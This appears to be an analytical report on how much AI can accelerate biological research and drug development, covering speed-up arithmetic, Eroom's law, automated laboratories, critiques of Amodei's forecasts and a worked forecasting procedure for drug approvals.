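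Industrial fermentation is manufacturing. For decades, companies have used engineered microbes to make insulin. Once they have a good strain, they can repeat the process and start each batch from frozen stock, which gives the cells less time to evolve. Finding a good strain is much less predictable. Jay Keasling's group spent five years moving the genes for artemisinin, a malaria drug, from the wormwood plant into microbes. They increased the yield of an early ingredient 100,000-fold but still needed to re-engineer the whole set of nine genes to make the drug widely available. Testing just two versions of each gene in every combination would require building 512 (2⁹) designs.

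Some systems without living cells now work as designed on the first attempt. *Designing synthetic cellular systems that just work* describes an experiment by Endy's laboratory and its collaborators with PURE, a mixture of 108 kinds of molecule that can make proteins outside a cell. The researchers used a simulation of how the molecules move and react to choose amounts of tRNA, the molecules that carry building blocks to a growing protein. They designed some mixtures to make a protein faster and others to make it slower, and the mixtures did so the first time, without any adjustment of the simulation to fit the experiments.

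This is a small but real success for the engineering approach. The measurements matched the predictions only qualitatively, and the researchers controlled 21 of the 108 kinds of molecule and tuned a single function. According to The Century of Biology, the underlying model took six years to build. The experiment also succeeded under conditions in which most of the assumptions hold. The researchers knew every ingredient, they could test the result quickly, and nothing in the mixture could reproduce. The setup is close to the disposable system Endy suggested as a fallback.

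The comparison is therefore a good guide for some tasks and a poor one for others.

| Task | How well the comparison works | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making a known DNA sequence | Very well | The design is complete, and sequencing can check the copy |
| Making more of a product with a proven strain | Well | The process is already known, and each batch starts afresh |
| Tuning a cell-free mixture | Fairly well | Researchers know every ingredient, and nothing evolves |
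| Designing a protein to bind a familiar target | Partly | Tests are quick, but success varies greatly between targets |
| Building a many-part circuit in a living cell | Poorly | Parts affect each other and the cell |
| Finding a drug for a poorly understood disease | Very poorly | The right target is unknown, and decisive tests take years |

A claim that AI will speed up "biology" usually covers several of these rows. People who have seen fast progress in the top row may expect the same in the bottom row.

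### Does the comparison cause overestimation?

In *Reconfiguring the challenge of biological complexity as a resource for bio-design*, Szymanski and Henriksen argue that machine metaphors do harm. Engineers describe long periods of tinkering as a "design-build-test-learn cycle", which sounds orderly and gives people unrealistic expectations of what is possible. The metaphors also make biology seem to lag behind a schedule set by computing. Szymanski and Henriksen would rather treat cells' ability to adapt as a resource. In directed evolution, for example, researchers produce many variants, keep the best and repeat, so they don't need to predict which design will work.

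Endy also dislikes the cycle's popularity, but for nearly the opposite reason. The Century of Biology reports that he regrets helping to spread the slogan and argues that it has led bioengineers to accept endless trial and error as normal when they should be developing standard parts. The slogan may therefore raise outsiders' expectations too high while also making engineers less ambitious than they should be.

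These are arguments rather than experiments, and the comparison may accompany high expectations without causing them. An investor who already believes in a company will use a flattering comparison to justify the investment. People can also expect too much without making the comparison. According to an article in strategy+business, expectations for the biotech industry were far too high because investors and entrepreneurs didn't understand what a business based on science requires. The virologists in the laboratory trial knew that cells aren't machines, but they still overestimated the novices.

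Endy's forecast about high school students is the clearest case in which the comparison probably caused an overestimate. He derived it directly from what standard parts had done for other kinds of engineering. The record of genetic engineering, in which one oscillator had taken a year, is unlikely to have led him to predict several dozen parts in a few weeks.

The comparison may also make people overrate how well they understand drug development, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone satisfied with the explanation "AI designs the molecule, a laboratory makes it and a trial tests it" would soon find gaps in their understanding if they had to explain how researchers choose the target, or why a drug that works in mice might fail in patients.

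Researchers could test both ideas at once. They would ask everyone for the probability that the same AI-designed drug will get past phase 2. One randomly chosen group would read that scientists had "programmed" and "manufactured" the drug, and another would read a plain description. Before answering, half of each group would also have to explain how a design becomes a medicine. If the comparison causes overestimation, the first group should give higher probabilities. If it does so by making people feel they understand the process, the difference should be smaller among those who had to explain it.

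## How much faster design shortens biological research

The comparison with manufacturing suggests that AI should make drug design much faster. How much sooner patients would then get a drug depends on how much of the total time goes into design.

### The limit on the total speed-up

Let f be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and suppose that AI makes this part s times faster. If the whole project originally took one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part now takes f/s. The project as a whole is therefore this many times faster:

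1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

An illustrative drug programme lasts 12 years, with 4 years of work before human trials and 8 years of trials and review. If AI makes the pre-trial work four times faster, that work takes one year and the whole programme takes 9, making it 1.33 times faster. If AI makes the pre-trial work instant, the programme still takes 8 years and is only 1.5 times faster. Better design tools can't exceed that limit unless they also change what happens in the trials.

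These numbers are fairly realistic. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years and median clinical development at 8.3 years. If all the work before clinical development were instant, a 15-year programme would be about 1.8 times faster. Santoro (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate ready for safety tests, roughly three to four times faster than the usual four to six years.

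Once the early work is four times faster, a modest improvement in trials saves more time than any further improvement in design. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. In the 12-year example, a 20% cut saves 1.6 years, while making the early work instant would save only one more year. But OpenAI also reports that trials have been getting longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

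### Multiplying the chances of success

A faster project can still fail. If a project has three independent steps and a 60% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Most people would guess a higher number because each step is more likely than not to succeed. Raising the chance of passing one step to 90% increases the total to only 32.4%, and raising it to 100% gives 36%.

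Alexandra Snyder, head of research at Generate:Biomedicines, described drug success as the product of three factors at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Building Access to Tomorrow's Medicines* (2025). A drug needs the right target, the right molecule for that target and the right patients. Snyder said that people sometimes blame AI for a failure when the molecule was good but the target was wrong. Her company uses AI mainly to design molecules, so it has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. If each factor has a 60% chance of being right and AI raises the molecule's chance to 90%, about two-thirds of projects will still fail.

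Increasing any one factor by half increases the total by half, but a weak step has more room to improve. A 20% chance of success could in principle rise fivefold, while a 90% chance can rise by only a ninth. For most drugs the weakest step is phase 2, where trials usually reveal whether the target was badly chosen.

Improvements at a late step also save more money. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a phase 1 trial, $13 million for phase 2, and $20 million or more for phase 3. At the industry's usual success rates, trial spending comes to about $175 million per approved drug, including spending on drugs that fail. Raising phase 1 success from 52% to 87% would cut that total by about 12%. Raising phase 2 success by the same factor would cut it by about 31%, because fewer drugs would fail after two trials. The calculation leaves out laboratory work and the cost of tying up money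 for years, so the true totals are far higher.

### When the steps are not independent

Suppose half of a company's projects concern well-understood diseases and have a 90% chance of passing each of three steps, while the other half concern poorly understood diseases and have a 30% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 60%, as before. But 37.8% of the projects succeed rather than 21.6%, because a project that passes one step is probably for a well-understood disease and will probably pass the next.

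Now suppose AI raises the success rate of the first step to 90% for every project. If the steps were independent, overall success would rise by half. Here it rises only from 37.8% to 40.5%, because the extra projects that pass the first step are all hard ones, and most of them fail later. AI could therefore improve phase 1 results a lot but hardly affect approvals. So far, AI-discovered drugs have succeeded in phase 2 at an ordinary rate, which is weak evidence against this.

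Multiplying the success rates for the steps is still correct if each rate counts only the projects that reached that step, as published clinical success rates do. The mistake is to raise one rate and assume that the others will stay the same.

### Eroom's law

Drug researchers have gotten much better tools before, but their productivity still fell. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's Law for computer chips.

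*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements that should have helped. Chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein fell tenfold.

Eroom's law describes a decline in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have since roughly doubled, but spending grew much faster over the whole period. Part of the decline reflects higher standards. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s used patients as "experimental material" in ways that would horrify people today. A new drug also has to improve on all the good, cheap ones that already exist.

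The long fall stopped around 2010, but the recovery has been modest. Scannell attributes the recovery partly to genetics, which helps researchers find drugs for rare diseases, so each new drug suits fewer patients. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the largest companies' cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Their expected return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost per new drug at over $3.5 billion.

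Deloitte adds that every edition of its annual report identified some technology as a possible solution, and that each technology took longer to improve productivity than optimists had expected. This is a useful base rate for forecasting AI's effect, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without the earlier tools, and AI may improve something they did not.

### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley attribute the decline to tests getting worse at predicting what would happen in patients, even as researchers got better at testing large numbers of candidates. They measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between how candidates score in the test, which might use cells or mice, and how they perform in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless.

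They modelled the choice of candidates and found that, in much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. The table gives an example, calculated with their main model, of the share of selected candidates that would work in patients if 1% of all candidates would.

| Correlation between test and patients | Selecting the best 1 in 10,000 | Selecting the best 1 in 100,000 |
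|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 21% to 28%, while raising the correlation to 0.5 gives 34%. With a correlation of 0.1, the extra candidates make almost no difference.

Using several mediocre tests doesn't fully solve the problem. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70. A second test can make the selection worse if its results mostly match the first test's and are a poor guide to results in patients.

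This could explain Eroom's law. Where a disease had a good test, researchers found good drugs, the drugs became cheap generics, and companies moved on to diseases with worse tests. Scannell and Bosley present this as a hypothesis, which is hard to check because companies rarely measure these correlations. But it fits the history well and explains how tools could improve a thousandfold without producing more drugs per dollar.

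If they are right, AI that only generates more molecules will help much less than AI that predicts which ones will work in people. Scannell expects a modest effect in the near term because AI needs good training data, and the data are poor for the diseases that still lack good drugs. He also blames incentives. A company can patent a molecule, but once a trial shows that a target works, competitors can use that knowledge for free, so companies invest too little in better tests. Scannell wrote before today's AI agents, and his description of AI as pattern recognition is dated, but his points about data and incentives still apply.

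### The case for a large acceleration

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) makes the best-known argument for a much larger effect. Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory work. The 5 to 10 years start when such a system exists, so results from weaker models can't refute the prediction.

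Amodei predicts progress at about ten times the normal speed. If each project had to become ten times faster, AI would have to speed up work that takes at least 90% of the project's time. Otherwise, the remaining work alone would take more than a tenth of the original time. The 12-year drug programme would have to take about 14 months. Faster design alone can't achieve this, but Amodei expects AI to do or direct nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments and inventing new methods.

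His main argument is about major discoveries rather than individual drugs. He estimates that these discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talent could increase their rate at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

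Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them in parallel. The speed-up formula doesn't limit this kind of gain. A hundred ten-year projects started together still take ten years, but they produce a hundred results instead of one. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

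Amodei also expects shorter trials. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. If a trial takes two years to recruit patients and one year to treat them, this reduction could cut recruitment to six months and the whole trial from three years to 18 months. As an example of what is possible, Amodei cites the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve.

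Each of these routes changes a different term in the formulas.

| Route | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faster design | s, for the early work | 12 years become 9 |
| Parallel projects | The number of candidates, not the time for each | Twice as many approvals, for twice the trial spending |
| Automated laboratories | s for laboratory work, and the number of designs tested | More rounds of testing before trials begin |
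| Better targets | The chance of success | 10% becomes 20%, so an approval takes 5 candidates instead of 10 |
| Larger effects | f, because AI now shortens trials too | With trials cut from 8 years to 4 and early work to 1, 12 years become 5 |

The average number of candidates needed per approval is one divided by the chance of success, so doubling the chance halves the number. If better targets double that chance, a company can get twice as many approvals from the same number of trials, but no particular drug reaches the market sooner.

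### Results from automated laboratories

The largest published test of AI-directed laboratory work is a February 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 chose recipes for making a protein using the contents of broken-open cells. Ginkgo's robots mixed the ingredients and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next round. They tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more of it per litre.

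The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes significant limitations. People loaded the machines, fixed unreliable liquid handling, bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 asked for, and improved both the DNA and the cell extract halfway through. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped after these changes, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices. The $698 figure came from the other group's paper rather than a side-by-side test.

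The experiment also illustrates the problem of predictive validity, because even a test of the same reaction in a different container was an imperfect guide. The robots screened recipes in tiny wells, but the record was for larger tubes. Among the six best recipes, the one with the highest output in the wells came fifth in the tubes, and the cheapest recipe had the lowest output in the wells. This doesn't show that the screening was useless, since the measurements in the wells were noisy and these six were already a select group.

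OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) claims that "in much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration". That seems right for this task. Each round of reactions took about 20 hours, so six consecutive rounds required only about five days of waiting. If everything else, which took the other 97% of the six months, had been instant, the project would have been about 36 times faster. But few questions in medicine have a decisive test that takes less than a day.

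Other automated laboratories have produced useful results on narrow tasks. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes one that improved an enzyme used to read DNA. After three rounds, the best version made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial enzyme. The share of designs that counted as hits rose from about 60% to 70%, even though gains in this kind of work usually shrink with each round. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) reports that the AutoDNA laboratory adjusts its procedures to suit the available instruments.

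*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that automated laboratories can complete parts of the research cycle within a limited setup, and that they depend on far more than a language model. None of these results measures how much faster a whole research programme becomes. Measuring that would require giving an automated laboratory and a conventional team the same goal and budget.

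### Replies to Amodei

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty argues that many of the limits on biology are physical. McCarty points out that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which almost all molecular biology experiments require, takes up to a week. *E. coli* bacteria divide about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day. Growing one cell into a million takes 20 divisions, so it takes under seven hours for the bacteria and nearly three weeks for the human cells, regardless of how intelligent the experimenter is.

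AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, and biologists can also make each round faster. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with a marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, and finding cheaper ways to make DNA. He argues that the physical work has to get faster before AI can have its full effect, partly because AI needs data from experiments.

Unexpected problems are another obstacle to automation. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months working out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

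Amodei's evidence that a lack of talent limits discovery is also weaker than it looks. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many odd bacterial systems besides CRISPR, and most have not become important tools, so CRISPR may seem an obvious idea only in hindsight. The same researchers may make several discoveries because early success brings them money and good colleagues, although Amodei points out that projects often succeeded without massive funding. He also says that some discoveries came years late because the scientific community did not support promising ideas. Somebody had already thought of those ideas, so more talent would not necessarily have brought the discoveries sooner.

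The COVID-19 vaccine trials are a poor guide to how quickly most trials can run. So many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon see whether the vaccines worked, whereas Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Deloitte also credits the speed to flexible regulators, protocols agreed in advance and unprecedented investment, and says that the urgency faded with the emergency. A more effective drug also still has to be tested for safety. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

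These replies make a tenfold acceleration of new medicines within 5 to 10 years look unlikely, but a large one is still possible. Shortening a programme from 12 years to 5 would be a huge change, and laboratory research with quick tests could speed up much more than that.

Eroom's law is a weaker objection to Amodei than it first appears, because most of the earlier tools increased the number of candidates that researchers could make and test. If AI instead made tests better at predicting results in patients, Scannell and Bosley's model implies that even a small improvement would be very valuable. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can do this without many years of new data from animals and patients. Snyder, whose company would benefit if AI could, told the workshop that "the AI part in some ways is the easy part" and that bringing the data together is one of the major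 challenges.

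## How to assess a claim and turn it into a forecast

Most claims about AI and the speed of biology are too vague to score. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), scientists at some of the largest drug companies say AI has cut the time needed to produce new molecules and get them into trials by as much as half. That figure describes the best case, and readers can't infer from it when more drugs should reach patients.

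Novo Nordisk gives more useful figures in the same article. It says AI has reduced the number of design rounds from about eight to three and the length of each from eight weeks to four. Design therefore takes 12 weeks instead of about 64, which saves about a year, or 8% of a 12-year drug programme.

### The procedure

1. Restate the claim as an event that anyone could observe, with a date. Otherwise it can never turn out to be wrong. Waqas Haque, whose team counts AI-enabled drugs in trials, expects a "sharp uptick" within one to three years. The team found 129 such drugs in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. At that pace there would be about 183 by March 2029, so a checkable version of his claim is that the count will pass 200 by then.
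2. Find the stage of research that the work has reached, because the chance of success depends heavily on it. Money is not a stage. According to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*, Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion without putting a drug into human trials.
3. Ask what would have happened without the AI. The psoriasis pill zasocitinib acts on the same protein as an older drug, Sotyktu, so patients would have had a pill of this kind anyway. AI can take credit for the difference between the two drugs at most, and chemists without AI might also have improved on the first one.
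4. Ask how many attempts people made and how well a simple method would have done. Novartis says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease. That is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates it examined and how many older methods would have found. Failures are also worth looking up. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial.
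5. Check whether the answer was already in the literature. If it was, the AI may do much worse on a question that nobody has answered. The lead investigator of the rentosertib trial says that nobody had linked the drug's target to fibrosis before. Anyone can test this by searching for papers from before Insilico chose the target.
6. Look for a replication by people who had no part in the original work, because they don't share the first team's materials or its interest in the result.
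7. List the steps that remain and how long each usually takes. This can rule out a date without any need to judge the science. If Isomorphic treated its first patient at the end of 2026, the usual 10.5 years would put approval in mid-2037.
8. Start from a base rate, so that an appealing story doesn't set the first number.
9. Adjust the base rate for the evidence, according to how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true.
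10. Write the resolution criteria before the result comes in. Afterwards it is tempting to pick the definition that makes the forecast right.
11. Record the probability, the date and the main reasons, and score the forecast once the answer is known. People misremember what they predicted, and the written reasons help to show whether a good score was luck.

### Updating in odds

Suppose the base rate is 30% and some new evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The evidence doubles the odds from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, which raises the probability to about 46%. Doubling the probability itself to 60% would be a mistake, because the same method would turn 60% into 120%.

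The correct method is to double the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Doubling them gives 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 similar claims, 30 are true and 70 are false. If the evidence turns up for 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, it turns up for 18 true claims and 21 false ones. Of those 39 claims, 46% are true.

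A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 63%, but only if it is independent of the first. A news story that repeats a press release would not raise the probability further.

### How much each kind of evidence should count

Evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Nobody appears to have measured these chances for claims about AI in biology, so the figures below are judgments.

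| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Factor | A 30% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Preprint with full methods and data | 80% | 40% | 2 | 46% |
| Successful replication by an independent team | 75% | 15% | 5 | 68% |
| Clear positive result in a large randomized trial | 80% | 4% | 20 | 90% |

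An announcement gets a low factor because a company has reasons to make one even when the result won't hold up. The factor should be higher if the company also reports its failures or gives a figure that outsiders can check. A preprint lets critics look for errors, but it appears before formal review. A trial gets the highest factor because random assignment and a goal set in advance leave few ways for a useless treatment to look good.

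Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reported that the drug had made patients younger according to six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from protein measurements. All six clocks used data from the same 42 patients over the same 12 weeks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be. The patients also had a serious lung disease, and the drug might have lowered their estimated ages by helping their lungs, which wouldn't mean it slows ageing in anyone else.

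Reviewers had examined the methods before the result appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*, but peer review doesn't make up for the small number of patients. A factor of 1.5 still seems about right, so someone who had given a 2% chance that rentosertib slows ageing in healthy people would now say 3%. The cardiologist Eric Topol is similarly cautious in Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*, calling the drug encouraging but saying there is no definitive trial yet.

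A randomized trial is strong evidence only for the claim it tests. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that a trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu in 604 patients. If the drugs were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one less than once in a million trials. But the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the result depended on AI, because nobody ran the same project without it.

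Finding no significant difference is evidence too. The laboratory trial with novices had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, so it had a 64% chance of missing it. If AI had no effect, the trial had about a 95% chance of finding no significant difference. The ratio of these two chances is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, which lowers a 50% belief in a doubling to 40%. A drop from 50% to 5% based on the headline result alone would be too large.

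### A superforecaster's method

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the LEAP surveys, told the Forecasting Research Institute how he answered two of the panel's questions. Neither question was about biology, but his method also applies well there.

One question was what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland first checked what each term meant and whether an official definition might change before the deadline. He then checked whether the starting figure, 0.27% in late 2024, was measured the same way as the final figure would be. The starting figure covered only Waymo, so the answer would also depend on how openly other companies reported their trips.

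He estimated that the share was doubling every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland suspects that the experts gave too little weight to regulation and other physical and practical barriers.

He also did a "pre-mortem", in which he imagined that the forecast had failed and asked why. Permissive regulators and a sudden expansion by Tesla could make his numbers too low. An accident followed by a regulatory backlash could make them too high. A single year without growth would cut his 2030 forecast in half.

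The second question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Mayland read the rules of the institute that awards the prize and found that it waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding it. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he gave only a 2% probability for that deadline. Clinical trials and regulatory reviews impose similar delays on drugs, and people who follow only AI progress can easily overlook them.

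Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His biggest reason was a statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis missed his deadline for Isomorphic's trials, which is a reason to discount his dates, although drug trials depend on much more than his staff. Nobody can score the 40% yet, so it is not evidence that Mayland's judgment was better than the panel's.

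### Will China approve rentosertib by the end of 2031?

Rentosertib is a good example for a worked forecast because it meets the strictest definition of "AI-discovered" and recently entered phase 3. The trial is entirely in China, so the forecast question should name the Chinese regulator.

The forecast resolves "yes" if China's National Medical Products Administration approves rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis on or before 31 December 2031. Conditional approval counts, but approval for another disease or permission to run another trial does not. The source for resolution is the regulator's published decisions or, if those are unclear, Insilico's filings with the Hong Kong stock exchange.

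The base rate is 52%, the share of drugs entering phase 3 that eventually win approval in the US. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites the FDA's public guide, which puts the share of drugs that move on from phase 3 much lower, at 25% to 30%. The 52% deserves more weight because it comes from a documented set of thousands of drug programmes, but the gap between the two figures is a reason to give the forecast a wide range.

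The good phase 2 results shouldn't raise the estimate much, because most drugs that reach phase 3 had encouraging phase 2 results and the base rate already reflects that. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, which is reassuring. But the trial was small and short, and Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the researchers called for larger and longer ones. Two earlier drugs for IPF, pamrevlumab and ziritaxestat, also looked promising in phase 2 and then failed in phase 3.

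Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is also fairly small, at 320 patients. AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025) describes a successful trial of another drug for the disease, with 1,177 patients. Those on the higher dose lost 68.8 millilitres less lung capacity than those on a placebo. If half of the patients in rentosertib's trial get the drug, and the yearly change in lung capacity has a standard deviation of 270 millilitres, the trial has about a 63% chance of detecting a benefit as large as nerandomilast's. The chance rises to about 98% if the gap of 119 millilitres seen in phase 2 holds up over a year. Effects in small early trials often shrink in larger ones, so rentosertib's true benefit may well be closer to nerandomilast's.

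In the drug's favour, Excélsior reports that China has given it a special status for innovative therapies, which may speed up the review. AI's involvement shouldn't change the estimate, because too few AI-discovered drugs have finished phase 3 to compare them with other drugs.

Together, these points seem to justify multiplying the odds by about 0.6. The base rate of 52% means odds of 1.1, and 1.1 × 0.6 is 0.66, or a 40% chance of eventual approval. A factor of 0.4 would give about 30%.

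The remaining question is when the drug might be approved. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Patients take the drug for a year, which leaves about two years to recruit them. Adding the average US review time of 1.3 years puts approval in early 2031. The lead investigator's estimate of three to four years from the start of phase 3 looks optimistic, because three years would put approval before the expected date of the results.

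| Deadline | Chance that an eventual approval comes in time | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 2% | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| End of 2030 | 35% | 14% | 6% to 26% |
| End of 2031 | 75% | 30% | 20% to 45% |
| End of 2033 | 95% | 38% | 27% to 51% |

The second column is a judgment based on those dates, and slow recruitment is the most likely reason for it to be wrong. Moving the deadline from the end of 2030 to the end of 2031 doubles the forecast without any change in opinion about the drug.

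Naming a different regulator would change the forecast even more. A reasonable forecast for FDA approval by the end of 2031 is about 2%, because Insilico would probably need another large trial outside China first. Approval in China doesn't guarantee approval in the US either. dpa-AFX's *Back To The Drawing Board* (2026) describes a combination of liver cancer drugs that China approved in January 2023 and the FDA refused in July 2026 for the third time. The FDA's latest objection was to a manufacturing site, and the agency said the trial results remained strong.

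This forecast could take five years to settle, so it helps to add forecasts of earlier events, such as whether the trial will finish recruiting by the end of 2028 and whether it will meet its main goal. Their outcomes also show when to revise the main forecast. A clear success in the trial should raise it to around 90%, if there is still time for the review.

### How the definition changes the forecast

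Many people ask when regulators will approve "the first AI-discovered drug" without naming a specific drug. The answer then depends mostly on what counts as "AI-discovered".

People involved with zasocitinib describe AI's role in it differently. Graham Heap of Takeda told Dermatology Times that AI greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, told Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that his company combines a physics-based method with AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI, he also said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

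Manifold Markets' *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, a play-money prediction market, has unusually careful resolution criteria. AI must have helped to generate the final structure of the molecule, and "post-hoc optimization" isn't enough. Drugs don't count if AI only found the target, and neither do new uses of approved drugs. Some cases are still ambiguous. Nimbus used machine learning and physics to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and it's unclear whether that counts as helping to generate a molecule. Generate:Biomedicines says it "optimized" its asthma antibody, GB-0895, using AI, which might be excluded as post-hoc optimization.

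The table gives the chance that the FDA approves at least one qualifying drug under different definitions. It covers only the drugs listed, so other candidates could raise the lower figures slightly.

| Definition | Drugs that count | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggested a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib | Happened in 2022 | Happened in 2022 |
| Software helped to design the molecule, including physics-based software | Zasocitinib, GB-0895 | 95% | 98% |
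| Machine learning shaped the molecule, and zasocitinib doesn't qualify | GB-0895 | Under 1% | 34% |
| AI found the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | Under 1% | 1% |

The approval forecast for zasocitinib starts from the usual 91% approval rate for drugs under review. The trial results justify raising it to 95%, since Takeda says the drug met its main goals and all 44 ranked secondary goals in both of its main trials. By contrast, the FDA turned down Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug in November 2026 after its phase 3 trial failed to show that patients lived longer.

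A tighter deadline would lower the forecast for zasocitinib's approval. The FDA's decision is due by the end of March 2027, but *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after losing many people in 2025. Factory problems could also cause a first refusal, though a refusal often delays a drug rather than ending it. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* reports that the FDA rejected a melanoma treatment for the second time in April 2026 and approved it in August. A forecast of 88% by the end of March and 95% by the end of the year would allow for these possible delays.

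If a question's wording leaves it unclear whether zasocitinib counts, forecasters also have to predict how the judge will rule. Someone who is certain the drug will be approved but sees only a 50% chance that the judge will count it should forecast 50%, before allowing for other candidates.

### Whom to rely on

Biologists are the best people to ask which steps remain, what tends to go wrong and whether a result was already known. AI researchers are a better choice for questions about how soon a model will reach a given score or whether a newer model has fixed an old weakness. Superforecasters are most useful for finding base rates, checking the exact terms and turning everyone's information into a probability.

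The evidence for this division of labour is limited. The superforecasters' lead in the survey by Parry and colleagues is based on a single laboratory trial, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters made larger errors than experts on AI test scores. Their advantage may therefore disappear when the answer depends mainly on how fast AI improves.

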